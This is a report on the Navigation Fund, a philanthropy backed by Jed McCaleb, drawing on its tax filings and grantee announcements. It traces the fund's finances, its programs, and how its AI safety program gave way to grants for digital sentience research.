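# The Navigation Fund: Jed McCaleb's philanthropy and AI safety grants

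## Jed McCaleb's fortune and the fund's finances: what the tax filings show

The Navigation Fund is a US grantmaking foundation in Berkeley, California, that launched in November 2023 with about $1.3 billion. The money almost certainly came from Jed McCaleb, a programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. The fund announced five programs at launch: farm animal welfare, climate change, criminal justice reform, open science and "Safe AI". The last made it a potential large donor to AI safety, meaning research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. By February 2026 the fund's home page, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, listed only climate, farm animals and criminal justice.

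US nonprofits must publish a yearly tax return. The fund's returns for 2023 and 2024, as charity databases have extracted them, are the best evidence of what it owns and whom it pays, but much weaker evidence of who ultimately receives the money.

### McCaleb and XRP

McCaleb grew up in Arkansas, the son of a single mother, and first became known for eDonkey, a file-sharing network of the early 2000s. In 2010 he started Mt. Gox, which became the biggest bitcoin exchange of its day. He sold it in 2011, three years before it collapsed. He then co-founded two cryptocurrency ventures, Ripple in 2012 and Stellar in 2014, and later Vast, a southern California company building a commercial space station.

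Most of McCaleb's wealth comes from XRP, the currency of the ledger that he and two other engineers began writing in 2011. Ripple's *The Stand is Finally Out of Tacos*, named after the "tacostand" wallet in which he kept his coins, gives the company's account of this history. The software generated 100 billion XRP at the start and allowed for no more. The founders gave 80 billion to Ripple and kept 20 billion, of which McCaleb held 9 billion. He left in June 2013 after falling out with the company over its direction, and announced that he would sell his stake as fast as he could.

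McCaleb could not sell his XRP quickly. A 2014 agreement restricted his sales, and Ripple later accused him of breaking it. CoinDesk's *Ripple Settles $1 Million Lawsuit With Former Executive and Founder* describes the dispute, which concerned nearly 100 million XRP, then worth just over $1 million, or about a cent each. At that price, his original 9 billion would have been worth about $90 million. The February 2016 settlement put the 5.3 billion XRP that he and his children still held into escrow and tied his sales to daily trading volume. Because of these restrictions, he was still selling when XRP rose to many times its 2015 price, which probably made him far richer than the quick sale he had wanted. He did not empty the wallet until 2022.

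Forbes estimated McCaleb's fortune at about $3.9 billion in March 2026, in an article preserved by QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026). In 2025, McCaleb and his wife, the biologist Seemay Chou, joined the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their money. In their pledge letter, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb* (2025), they go further than the standard wording and promise "the vast majority of our wealth during our lifetime".

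The couple also founded the Astera Institute in 2020, a nonprofit that runs and funds research in science and AI. It is separate from the Navigation Fund, though Chou has a leading role in both.

### How $1.309 billion arrived

The fund existed for about a year before it became publicly known. Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund* dates its formation to 2022 and lists an earlier name, the Further Future Foundation. Its legal name is now the Navigation Charitable Fund. For 2022 it filed only a Form 990-N, the electronic notice that very small charities file instead of a return. The Internal Revenue Service recognized it as tax-exempt in March 2023, according to Holdings' *Navigation Charitable Fund*. By 3 November 2023 it was hiring program officers, the staff who find and recommend grants in one cause. *Open positions* (paigem, 2023) shared the fund's advertisements for these jobs with a forum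 for earth scientists.

The fund reported $1,309,000,000 in contributions for 2023, all from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity in California. The gift also appears in the giver's records. Kindora's *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation* lists a grant of $1.309 billion to the Further Future Foundation for "sciences", more than twice the size of any other award it mentions. Newsday reported that the community foundation's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023, up from $2.6 billion in 2022. That total presumably includes the grant to the fund, which would account for about two-thirds of the increase.

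McCaleb's name appears on neither side, which is normal for a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants, which the sponsor makes in its own name. The Silicon Valley foundation makes most of its grants through such accounts, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site critical of the foundation.

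So the link to McCaleb is an inference, though a good one. The 2016 settlement required him to donate 2 billion XRP to a donor-advised fund of his choice, but Ripple's description of the settlement doesn't name the sponsor. The $1.309 billion works out to about 65 cents for each of the 2 billion XRP, which is close to the market price in late 2023. However, the donor-advised fund could have sold its coins at any time after 2016, so the match may be chance. The people around The Navigation Fund are better evidence. Chou chairs its board, and writers covering the launch treated McCaleb's backing as common knowledge. *The Navigation Fund*, Eevee's entry in the online encyclopedia of the effective altruism movement, names him as the funder. No public record points to any other donor.

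### Who runs it

No record shows McCaleb holding an office in the fund. The 2024 return, reproduced by Grantable, does not list him among the officers and directors. In November 2026, his biography on the Astera Institute website covered Astera, Stellar and Vast but not the fund. The same site still described Chou as the fund's chairperson.

David Coman-Hidy, the president, runs the fund from day to day, and the returns list no chief executive. He was previously president of The Humane League, an animal advocacy group that campaigns for food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The fund paid him $80,062 in 2023 and $360,904 in 2024, which fits a start in the autumn of 2023. Andrea Gunn, the executive vice president, earned $295,626 in 2024. Besides Chou, the unpaid board included Jeff Gramm, Jen Pahlka and, until July 2024, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly. None of them spent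 more than an hour and a half a week on fund work.

The 2024 return lists three program officers: Erin Keith for criminal justice, Jesse Marks for farm animals, and Karthik Ram for open science. Ram started in April 2024, according to The Org's *Karthik Ram*. Grantable's *Climate Change Grants*, a 2026 listing, includes a fourth, Liam St Louis, for climate. Grantable's *Farm Animal Welfare Grants* still listed Marks in April 2026. There is no sign of a change in the fund's top leadership in 2025 or 2026, but the evidence for those years is patchy, and for Gramm and Pahlka it ends with the 2024 return.

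Nobody on the 2024 list has AI in their title. The fund advertised for a Safe AI program officer at its launch, with pay starting at $200,000, according to the title of a forum post that Eevee cites. Form 990 requires a charity to list its officers, directors and key employees, plus its five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000. An employee who held the AI job for all of 2024 at the advertised pay would have earned more than any program officer on the list, and so should appear on it. The job was most likely vacant for some or all of that year, though the fund could have used a contractor.

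### Assets and payout

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at year end | $1,308,120,508 | $1,289,483,686 |
| Revenue | $1,313,153,667 | $18,953,079 |
| Expenses | $5,055,989 | $39,324,574 |
| Grants, within expenses | about $4.1 million | about $35.1 million |

The fund made almost no grants in 2023, when it had the money for only part of the year. In 2024 it granted $35.1 million and spent $4.2 million on operations. Its investments brought in $19 million, so its assets fell by only about 1.4%. Some databases list the fund's income as $441.4 million, and Holdings labels this figure revenue. Granted AI's *Navigation Charitable Fund* lists both $441.4 million of "income" and $19 million of revenue. The larger figure is probably gross receipts, which include the full proceeds from selling investments, without subtracting what they cost.

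The fund's $35.1 million in grants equaled about 2.7% of its year-end assets. If it gave that amount every year and earned no investment returns, its money would last almost 37 years.

The fund has since sped up its grantmaking, by its own account. In February 2026 its home page put the total at "over $60 million annually". Sixty million dollars would be about 4.7% of the fund's 2024 assets, but that percentage may overstate how much it is spending from those assets. The fund also offers to regrant other people's money, passing their gifts on to recipients it selects, and it does not say whether the $60 million includes any. If it counts a grant when the final recipient gets paid, some of the $60 million may have already left its accounts in 2024.

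The 2025 return would help to settle this, but it has not reached the databases. In October 2026, Grantable's latest year was still 2024. The delay is not suspicious, because with the usual extension the 2025 return is due in mid-November 2026. The tax authorities received the fund's 2023 return on 15 November 2024, the last permitted day.

### Private foundation or public charity?

Whether 2.7% is low depends partly on the fund's legal status. US law requires a private foundation, typically a charity with one rich donor, to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, but sets no such minimum for a public charity. For the fund, 5% would be about $65 million, nearly twice what it granted in 2024 and possibly a little more than it says it grants now.

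The fund is a public charity, so the 5% rule does not bind it. Eevee's entry calls it a private foundation, and Grantable's main profile cites a "Form 990-PF", the return that private foundations file, but both appear to be wrong. The 2023 return that Cause IQ lists is an ordinary Form 990, which private foundations may not use, and Holdings lists the fund as a "Public Charity". Grantable's own climate listing cites Form 990 for the 2024 figures. Its "990-PF" label seems to be a template, since the site also applies it to the Humane America Animal Foundation, another Form 990 filer, and leaves blank the fields that only a private foundation would fill in.

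The fund counts as a public charity even though its money came from a single source. The ordinary test measures how much of a charity's support comes from the public and caps how much of any one person's gifts can count, but the cap doesn't apply to grants from other public charities. All of the $1.309 billion can count because it came from the Silicon Valley foundation, whereas nearly all of it would have been excluded if McCaleb had given it directly. The test covers only five years, however. If the fund relies on this test, the 2023 gift drops out of the calculation after 2027, and without new outside support the fund could eventually become a private foundation, subject to a payout rule.

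### Where the money went first

| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Charitable | $1.75 million | $15.38 million | $17.1 million |
| Humane America Animal Foundation | $2.375 million | $14.24 million | $16.6 million |
| New York University | none | $5 million | $5 million |
| Six smaller payees | none | about $0.5 million | about $0.5 million |

Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund* lists the totals for the three large recipients beside the $35.1 million for 2024, as though they belonged to that year. They add up to $38.7 million, so they can't all be from 2024, but they do fit 2023 and 2024 combined. The $15.38 million for Vanguard Charitable is inferred from Grantable, which lists that amount as the largest grant of 2024. Adding the $1.75 million from 2023 gives Impala's total for Vanguard.

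Vanguard Charitable and Humane America received 84% of the money in 2024, and both pass money on. Vanguard Charitable, like the Silicon Valley foundation, sponsors donor-advised funds. It made about 24,270 grants worth nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Impala's *Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program*. Its return lists those grants but does not show which account each came from, so an outsider cannot identify the ones the Navigation Fund recommended.

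Humane America used to run the pet adoption site Adopt-a-Pet.com. Since 2021 its main program has been Food System Innovations, which works to reduce the use of animals for food, as Charity Navigator's *Humane America Animal Foundation* confirms. The two names refer to one legal entity, so the fund's $2,375,000 payment in 2023 is a single grant, which Cause IQ lists under "Food System Innovations" and Grantable's *Humane America Animal Foundation* lists under Humane America. Humane America also acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing donations for projects without charitable status of their own, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Food System Innovations*. It made 56 grants of its own in 2023, worth $8.0 million.

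The 2023 return lists grants to only two payees, but its description of the year's work counts 36 unnamed nonprofits: 17 in farm animal welfare, which shared $2 million, 14 in criminal justice, which shared $1.6 million, and five in climate, which shared $375,000. The farm animal and climate money adds up to $2,375,000, exactly the amount granted to Humane America. An animal charity therefore seems to have handled the fund's climate grants too. If so, the payee's name doesn't reliably show even which cause the money supported. The $1.75 million to Vanguard Charitable was labeled "Criminal Justice Reform" and roughly matches the total for the 14 criminal justice nonprofits.

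There is no public record of why the fund works this way. It had three employees in 2023, so it may have found it easier to pay dozens of small groups through organizations already set up to do so.

Grantable itemizes few direct grants for 2024. New York University received $5 million for a "new program area". VSV Leadership received $300,000 for "prototype development", Fideus Labs $70,000 for an open science project, and a consultant $51,000 for "movement support". The only itemized grant with a stated purpose related to AI is the $47,000 that Fortier Public Relations received for logistics on a project about digital sentience, the possibility that an AI system is conscious or can have good or bad experiences.

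Other recipients are known only because they announced their grants. 2i2c, a nonprofit that runs cloud computing for researchers, reports in *The Navigation Fund* that in 2024 the fund awarded it about $1.5 million over two years. Half of that would exceed the six smaller direct grants combined, so either an intermediary paid 2i2c or the payments began after 2024. An AI safety group could have received money in the same way without appearing in the fund's returns.

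## Animals, climate, criminal justice and open science: what the fund and its grantees announce

The fund gives most of its money through intermediaries, so its web pages and its grantees' announcements are often the only way to learn whom it supports and why. Both have limits as evidence. Strategy pages describe what the fund intends to do, and grantees rarely criticize a donor when announcing a grant. Many announcements omit the amount, and they don't cover the groups the fund turned down.

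### How the fund chooses

The fund hires people who have worked in a field and relies on their judgment about what to support there. The clearest example is Jesse Marks, who became its program officer for farm animal welfare in May 2024 after ten years at Animals Australia and five at Mercy for Animals, both of which campaign against factory farming. The frankest account of his job is *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker*, a late 2024 interview on the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp.

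The fund also says it gives priority to ambitious ideas that "would be severely limited without our involvement", and claims "a large appetite for well-planned risk". Granted AI's *Navigation Fund* reproduces these statements from the fund's grants page. The text probably dates from the end of 2025 or later, since open science is no longer among the areas in which the fund offers grants. Granted AI put the text under a heading about AI safety, but it doesn't include any offer of AI grants.

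Marks said a campaign against a food company may win a decision within two to six months, while he has worked on campaigns for new laws that took ten years or more. The fund's donors are willing to wait, so he can pay for the slower work. He also saw a funding gap for groups that have outgrown small grants but can't yet absorb several million dollars. A list of failed grants would be the best test of the fund's appetite for risk, but neither Marks nor the grants page provides one.

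### The dispute over invitations

Groups can usually apply to the fund only if a program officer invites them. The fund says an open call would lead to "hundreds – or even thousands – of wasted application hours" for organizations it cannot support. This is plausible given the figures from the Lawrence Foundation, which has an open call. It received 2,722 requests in its December 2025 round and funded 18. If each request took five hours to write, the unsuccessful groups spent about 13,500 hours on theirs.

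The objection is that invitations favor groups funders already know. A funder that never asks for applications may also underestimate how many good ones it misses. African Collaborative's *Lessons Learned From Our Open Application System* describes an open call that drew 849 applications for ten grants. The staff could not fund 839 groups they thought deserved money, but learned that the shortage of funding for African-led organizations was "deeper and wider than we ever imagined".

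Groups can contact the fund through an "Introduce Yourself" form on each program's page. According to Grantable, the form takes a few minutes, and groups can attach an existing annual report instead of writing something new. Program officers review the forms once a quarter and may get in touch within days, months or years, or not at all. Groups can also ask to meet a program officer at a conference.

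How well this works depends on how much attention the forms get. Marks said in the interview that he was "not particularly responsive" to them, though he meant to reply to everyone eventually. Access to him at conferences is limited too, and groups that can't afford to send anyone have only the form. At one conference, about a month after he started, he met around 40 people in four days and turned down at least as many.

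This problem could grow as the fund ages. In 2024 Marks was building his list of grantees from nothing, which left room for newcomers. He guessed that perhaps 80% of an established foundation's grantees are renewals.

The fund has a good case against long open applications but a much weaker one against short ones, a middle way that its argument overlooks. For its first round of 2026, Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal charities, asked for short expressions of interest. According to its *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients*, it received 447, assessed 91 applications and made 25 grants, so most of the unsuccessful groups never had to write a full application. The fund's form asks for about as little as an expression of interest, but it doesn't enter a group in a particular round or entitle it to a decision.

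The fund has made exceptions. In 2025 it ran an open call for AI tools that would help scientists, and another for climate experts leaving the federal government. The second led to nine six-month "Bridge Grants" that July. An open call makes sense for that group, because no program officer could have known everyone who was about to leave a federal agency.

### Farm animal welfare

The farm animal program has the most radical aim of the three that remain, which is ultimately to replace industrial animal farming with a food system that doesn't use animals. It also aims to get major institutions to take farm animals' interests more seriously. The fund supports campaigns to change government and food company policies, and works to strengthen the movement behind them. Its strategy divides the movement's strength into the number of people it can mobilize, its influence on public debate and its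 political influence. The fund pays particular attention to students and to cultural and political leaders.

The fund won't pay for farm sanctuaries or for campaigns to change individual diets. Grantable's 2026 copy of the strategy also lists alternative proteins, such as plant-based and cultivated meat, as "currently not prioritized", along with efforts to get more plant-based food into schools and other institutions. Marks said he admired many such projects but was turning them down to keep the program focused.

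The program's grantees include Obránci zvířat, a Czech group that campaigns against cages for hens; Animal Justice, which uses the law to protect animals in Canada; and Hive, which connects animal advocates around the world. Hive's work fits the program's interest in building the movement.

The amounts are harder to establish. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* describes a $200,000 grant to Obránci zvířat to defend the Czech cage ban and campaign for better treatment of chickens raised for meat. EA Funds recommended the grant to an unnamed partner, which could have been the Navigation Fund or, just as possibly, another animal funder.

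Some funders disclose more about their grants than the Navigation Fund does. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Farm Animal Welfare*, a public list of grants by one of the field's largest donors, includes $400,000 to Animal Justice Canada in 2025 for campaigns against cages. The Navigation Fund also supports the group, which fits Marks's account of his strategy. He says he looks for groups whose campaigns other donors already fund and helps them build strength for the long term.

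In 2024 the program spent the most in Europe and less in North America, which already receives far more animal welfare money than any other region. Marks said the program chose Europe because many multinational food companies are based there and because the European Union could use trade rules to change how farmers in Brazil raise chickens or farmers in Vietnam raise shrimp. Marks also said that a ban in one country makes a ban elsewhere seem possible.

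He planned to spend more in Asia and Latin America in 2025, though he was less sure what would work there. In countries where most people buy food at informal markets, a pledge by the biggest food companies covers only a small part of what people eat. One early step was to help pay for meetings of animal advocates in Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, planned for early 2025.

Marks believes that pressure on companies works, and he credits it with getting 40% of US hens, about 120 million birds a year, out of cages. But most of that happened before the fund existed, and it is little evidence about the longer-term work he wants to add. He also agreed with the criticism that US activists won hundreds of cage-free pledges and then turned to other issues before companies had carried out the pledges. He said that progress in a social movement is hard to measure and that he had not yet worked out how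 to measure it better.

### Climate change

The climate program focuses on risks and methods that its staff think other donors neglect. One of its two priorities is "derailment risk". *Managing Derailment Risk*, by SCRI, a group that studies climate risk, describes this as a vicious cycle in which damage from climate change distracts governments from cutting emissions, which leads to more damage. According to Grantable, the fund's examples include disasters and refugee crises that weaken political will, cuts to research on clean technology, and political polarization.

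The fund also supports two neglected ways of limiting warming. One is to cut "superpollutants" such as methane, which trap far more heat per ton than carbon dioxide. The other is to remove carbon dioxide from the air or the ocean and store it for the long term.

The program's other priority is research on emergency measures, such as stabilizing Antarctic glaciers or preserving sea ice, in case emissions don't fall fast enough. The Navigation Fund is one of four donors to the Arctic Sea Ice Restoration Research Fund, which is run by Ocean Visions, a nonprofit that works on ocean-based responses to climate change. The donors are listed together, without individual amounts.

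The most controversial of these measures is sunlight reflection, which would cool the Earth by sending a small share of sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents argue that the prospect of a cheap fix weakens the pressure to cut emissions. They also fear that research makes the technology more likely to be used, although no international body is ready to govern it. Because carbon dioxide would keep building up in the meantime, stopping suddenly could bring back the suppressed warming quickly.

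Funders of this research reply that studying a technology is different from using it. The Navigation Fund won't pay for deployment or advocacy for it, and it wants researchers from the Global South to take part. Stanford PACS's *How philanthropy can help tackle worst case climate change scenarios* presents another funder's view that the technology is controversial but research on it shouldn't be if the world needs to evaluate every option. That funder helped launch Reflective, a group working on the science and governance of sunlight reflection. It also supports Arête, which brings together glaciologists, oceanographers and climate modelers to predict how fast an ice sheet is changing and study whether anyone could slow its collapse.

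Ocean Visions answers the worry about distraction more directly, though it is writing about sea ice. It points out that the world was already doing too little about emissions, with or without this research, and considers it "an equally serious risk" not to explore ways of avoiding dangerous tipping points.

These replies meet only part of the objection. The world's neglect of emissions doesn't show that research into a fallback has no effect on them. The fund's rule against deployment limits what the fund pays for, but not what a government might later do with the results. The fund's strategy also gives critics some support, because it treats polarization as a threat to climate policy, and a public fight over dimming the sun could easily add to it.

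Still, derailment is also an argument for research. If climate damage may undermine efforts to cut emissions, it becomes more valuable to know whether an emergency measure would work or make things worse. Whether the research is worthwhile depends largely on how much it reduces other efforts, and neither the fund's strategy nor Ocean Visions's reply offers evidence on that.

### Criminal justice and nuclear safety

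The criminal justice program works only in the United States and aims to end mass incarceration. Grantable's *Transforming Criminal Justice Grants* sets out the fund's reasoning. The fund estimates that the country spends about $445 billion a year on the "carceral system" of policing, courts and prisons. The United States also has one of the highest incarceration rates in the world. The fund holds that this approach has never been a viable way to make communities safer. Defenders of long sentences disagree, arguing that people in prison can't commit crimes outside it.

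Much of the program supports alternatives to police and prisons. These include local efforts to prevent violence, treatment and harm reduction for people who use drugs, and crisis teams without police officers. The program also supports restorative justice, in which offenders try to repair the harm they did to victims. The fund prefers community-run programs that keep people entirely or almost entirely out of the criminal justice system.

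The rest goes to changing the criminal justice system and the debate about it. The fund supports training for public defenders, lawsuits, and campaigns for new laws. A campaign must improve life for people the system has directly affected, shrink the system, or win over unlikely allies. The program also trains journalists and helps advocates respond quickly to crime stories with evidence about alternatives.

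The early grants were small. The 2023 totals in Cause IQ average about $114,000 per criminal justice group, $118,000 per farm animal group and $75,000 per climate group.

According to its grants page, the fund supports nuclear safety work "through a partnership with Longview Philanthropy", an organization that advises large donors. Nuclear safety is not one of the fund's main programs, and the page mentions it in a single sentence, without listing an amount or recipients.

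### Open science and its move to Astera

The open science program paid for tools and practices that make research easier to share, check and reuse. By 2025 it offered three kinds of grant: an Innovation Fund, a Validation & Scaling Fund and a Growth Fund. Bri listed them in *The Navigation Fund Open Science Initiative*, written for a forum of people who design open scientific equipment.

Grantees of this program have been unusually open about what they received. The $1.5 million for 2i2c, the cloud computing nonprofit, pays for product management, delivery management and business development. Holdgraf writes in *Financial support from The Navigation Fund* that these roles are "traditionally difficult to fund in a young organization". The goal is for 2i2c to earn enough from its services to support itself.

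OurResearch, another nonprofit, received $688,800 over two years from the Navigation Fund for OpenAlex, its free index of the world's research. *OurResearch Receives $688,000 Grant from Navigation Fund* (Price, 2024) reported the award that November. The data were already open, but many people lacked the technical skills to use them, which was holding the project back. The grant was for a website that would let them find experts, spot trends and identify gaps in knowledge, and OurResearch immediately hired a developer to build it. OpenAlex's *2024 in Review* (2024) also reports $7.5 million over five years from Arcadia to put the index on a stable footing, more than four times as much per year as the Navigation Fund gave.

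As the grantees describe them, both grants fit the fund's claim that it fills gaps. The announcements cover plans, so they don't show whether 2i2c became self-supporting or whether more people now use OpenAlex. The Open Science Hardware Foundation received a smaller grant of $50,000 for a consultation event, according to *Navigation Fund Grant for Open Science Hardware Foundation* (2025).

The AI for Open Science call, which closed on 15 July 2025, offered up to $500,000 per project to applicants anywhere in the world. The money was for using AI in science rather than making AI safer. According to Research Connect, a directory of research funding, the fund wanted AI tools for tasks such as supporting peer review, improving the descriptions attached to datasets, and finding relevant knowledge. The fund favored tools that assist scientists, and it favored applicants with an established partner,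 such as a data repository or a scientific society.

The program ended soon afterward. The Navigation Fund still listed open science on its home page in November 2025 but had removed it by February 2026. Grantable's *Open Science Grants*, a 2026 listing, says that the program "has concluded" and that the fund's open science work will continue at the Astera Institute. The Navigation Fund no longer accepts proposals for the program, but existing grantees still report to the fund.

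Astera's approach to open science differs from the old program. *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026), a February 2026 post about its new priorities, placed open science experiments within Astera's life sciences work and did not mention the fund's program. In July 2026 Astera made its largest known commitment since that post, promising up to $20 million alongside $380 million from the US government's National Science Foundation for a network of automated laboratories. Astera will also help the 20 recipients share their work more openly, according to *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* (Moss, 2026).

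The Navigation Fund kept one part of the program, a rule for any research it funds. Researchers must share their results as soon as they are ready, without waiting for a journal to publish them. They must use licenses that allow reuse and deposit the work where people can find it through a permanent identifier. If the fund applies the rule to sunlight reflection, critics will be able to check the research, but governments interested in deployment will also have access to it.

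## The Safe AI program and the fund's AI grants: what partners and recipients report

Safe AI is the only one of the five programs the Navigation Fund announced in November 2023 that has no publicly known grantee. The fund has paid for other AI work, but most of it is about whether AI systems could be conscious rather than how to keep them from doing serious harm.

### The launch and the $20 million figure

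On 4 November 2023, Vincent Weisser posted *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer to lead* (2023) on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Most of the post was text from the fund's new website. On AI, the fund wrote that it would "explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes from AI".

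This was more tentative than what the fund wrote about its other causes, which it described as work it already supported or invested in. It used the future tense only for AI. The fund also didn't mention catastrophic risks or research on controlling AI systems, so by "Safe AI" it may have meant something broader than AI safety.

The forum post became known for the figure in its title. According to the title, the new program officer would "lead the distribution of $20M annually for AI safety", but the body of the post doesn't repeat this. The figure may have come from the job advertisement, but no copy seems to survive, and one reader of the post noticed that the openings were already gone. An early version of Eevee's encyclopedia entry gave $20 million a year as the whole fund's giving, and a later edit removed it. The entry cites Weisser's post, so its figure may come from a misreading of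 the title.

If the $20 million was for AI alone, it would have been more than half of the $35.1 million that the fund granted across all its causes in 2024. The same budget for each of the five programs would have come to $100 million a year, far more than the fund has ever reported giving. The figure is best treated as an unconfirmed report of what the fund hoped to do.

The few forum readers who commented on Weisser's post were surprised to have heard so little about the fund. One asked why nobody was promoting it more widely as a source of money for effective altruism projects, and another agreed that it seemed "surprisingly under-discussed". Part of the reason may be that the fund tends to invite applicants, so it had little to gain from publicity among people it did not plan to invite.

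### How the program disappeared

The fund advertised for four program officers at its launch and filled the jobs in climate, criminal justice and open science, but there is no sign that anyone took the Safe AI job. Grantable's copy of the 2024 return lists no AI officer, and no later announcement names one.

The program's end is harder to date. In September 2024, Washington Square News (2024), the student newspaper of New York University (NYU), still described the fund as a supporter of AI safety. By the summer of 2025, the fund had apparently replaced Safe AI with a narrower focus area, digital sentience. Research Connect's summary of the open science call that closed that July lists digital sentience alongside four focus areas that date from the launch.

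The November 2025 copy of the fund's home page mentions neither Safe AI nor digital sentience. So the fund probably removed Safe AI from its website between late 2024 and mid-2025, and digital sentience within a few months after that.

The fund does not appear to have explained either change in public. It may never have found the right person to run Safe AI. It relies on program officers to choose its grants, so a program without one could easily stall. But the fund gave $5 million to digital sentience research in 2024 with no AI officer on its staff list, so the vacancy can't fully explain the changes. The fund's leaders may have decided that AI sentience was more neglected than AI safety, or just found it more interesting.

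Some grant directories are out of date. In May 2026, Granted AI was still advertising an "AI Safety and Governance" program at the fund, for organizations and researchers working on "AI safety and alignment". Directly below, it quoted the fund's grants page, which offers no such program. Anyone who prepared an application based on that listing would have wasted time, which the fund says it wants to help people avoid.

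### The missing AI safety grants

Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, lists the Navigation Fund under "Not included" in its guide to donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). As of November 2026, the compiler's view was that the $20 million a year "seems to have not materialized". This is an informed guess, since the bulletin relies largely on public information, but the tax returns mostly support it.

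In its 2023 return, the fund described grants for farm animals, criminal justice and climate, but none for AI. The returns also put a fairly tight limit on how much it could have given directly for AI in 2024. Grantable counts nine grants that year, with a median of $70,000. Seven of the recipients are publicly known, and none is a known AI safety group, though the stated purpose of VSV Leadership's $300,000 grant, "prototype development", could cover almost anything. The median implies that neither of the other two grants was much larger than $70,000.

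A bigger AI safety grant would have had to go through an intermediary. Vanguard Charitable is the obvious candidate, but even if all of Vanguard's $15.38 million for 2024 had gone to AI safety, the total would have fallen short of $20 million. Some of that money almost certainly went elsewhere, because the fund had used Vanguard for criminal justice the year before and still had criminal justice grants to fund in 2024.

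No AI safety organization seems to have announced a grant from the fund either. Some recipients don't publicize their grants, so this is only weak evidence against any single small grant, but it is stronger evidence against a program of $20 million a year, which would have made the fund hard to overlook in a small field. The fund's tax returns for 2025 and 2026 are not yet available.

The AI work the fund did support is mostly on digital sentience. Much of the public detail comes from Longview Philanthropy, the fund's partner on nuclear safety. In *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025), Longview's Zach Freitas-Groff announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, a joint effort with the fund. The table leaves out the fund's call for AI tools for scientists.

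| Recipient | Purpose | Amount from the fund | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | Endowment of the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | $5 million | May 2024 | Grantable; the center |
| Fortier Public Relations | Logistics for an unnamed digital sentience project | $47,000 | 2024 | Grantable |
| Digital Sentience Consortium | Fellowships and applied projects | Not published | May 2025 | Freitas-Groff |
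| Pooled fund for AI and animals | Helping animal advocates use and prepare for AI | Not published | 2026 | The call for proposals |

### The endowment at New York University

In May 2024 the fund gave $5 million to endow what became NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The fund's 2024 tax return lists a $5 million grant to the university, which is almost certainly the same grant. It was about 14% of everything the fund granted that year. Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, added $1 million.

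In the return, the fund gave the grant's purpose as "New program area". It had announced Safe AI only six months earlier, so it probably saw digital sentience as a cause separate from that program from the start.

The center studies the minds of animals as well as AI systems, so even this grant is only partly for AI. The center grew out of a smaller NYU program that began in the fall of 2022. According to Washington Square News, the center's founder and director, Jeff Sebo, said it assesses consciousness and emotion in animals and AI by comparing their anatomy and behavior with those of humans. The comparison is harder for AI because a chatbot has no anatomy and learned to write about feelings from text that people wrote.

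The university invests the endowment and spends only part of it each year, so the center will keep benefiting from the fund's money even though the fund no longer lists digital sentience among its causes. At a typical spending rate of 4 or 5%, $6 million would provide $240,000 to $300,000 a year, enough for a few salaries.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

Freitas-Groff announced the consortium on 28 May 2025. Longview hosted it, and its partners were the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, the two donors behind the NYU endowment. Applicants had until 9 July to apply for one of three kinds of support.

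The broadest, Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, was for applied projects. It invited people to start new organizations, add programs to existing ones or do applied academic work. Longview thought the main obstacle was that so few people worked on the subject, so it wanted conferences, mentoring and a home for independent researchers. It was interested in how political systems might deal with AI that has preferences of its own, with ideas ranging from citizens' assemblies to trade between humans and AI. It also wanted to prepare for public debate by testing messages and finding experts the public would trust.

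The research fellowships funded people with doctorates in computer science, neuroscience or related fields, and some lawyers and social scientists, for one or two years. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, fellows at a university would get a salary of $55,000 to $100,000, benefits and a research budget worth another 10% of salary. Those not based at a university would get $80,000 to $125,000 a year and pay for their own health insurance and travel. Possible topics included finding which features of a computer system are associated with consciousness, and testing whether AI models can report accurately on their own internal states.

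The consortium chose research fellows for their promise and their interest in the subject. It asked for research plans but said it was not interested in funding specific proposals. This approach makes sense in a field with no agreed methods, where a detailed plan may be out of date within months, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge the results against.

A third track was for people who wanted to move into the field. Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* gives examples such as a student who needs money for a degree, a communications professional who wants to run surveys, and a civil servant exploring policy. Stipends depended on experience, cost of living and the length of the fellowship.

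In all three tracks, the ideal applicant would understand how digital sentience interacts with "AI-related existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. For applied projects, Longview also weighed the likely impact, the applicants' track record and the cost. It preferred people who approached the question sensibly over advocates of one answer.

There appears to be no public list of the winners or of what each partner paid. The best evidence of the round's scale is an appeal to donors that Longview published after the round closed, which Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* reproduces. Longview said it still had about $2.5 million in "vetted, shovel-ready, unfunded opportunities" from the consortium, so the round evidently attracted more good proposals than the partners were willing or able to fund. The appeal doesn't include the number of proposals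 they funded.

### The move to Astera and the 2026 round

The fund soon left the consortium. Longview Philanthropy later added a note to its two fellowship pages saying that the fund had passed the work on to the Astera Institute, which would develop it further. The note is undated, but the handover appears to have happened in the second half of 2025, since the fund removed digital sentience from the list of causes on its website between July and November.

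It is unclear whether the fund transferred staff, money, its commitments to fellows or only responsibility for the subject. Its open science work also moved to Astera soon afterward. Seemay Chou has a leading role at both organizations, so these transfers look more like a family dividing up its projects than a donor leaving a field.

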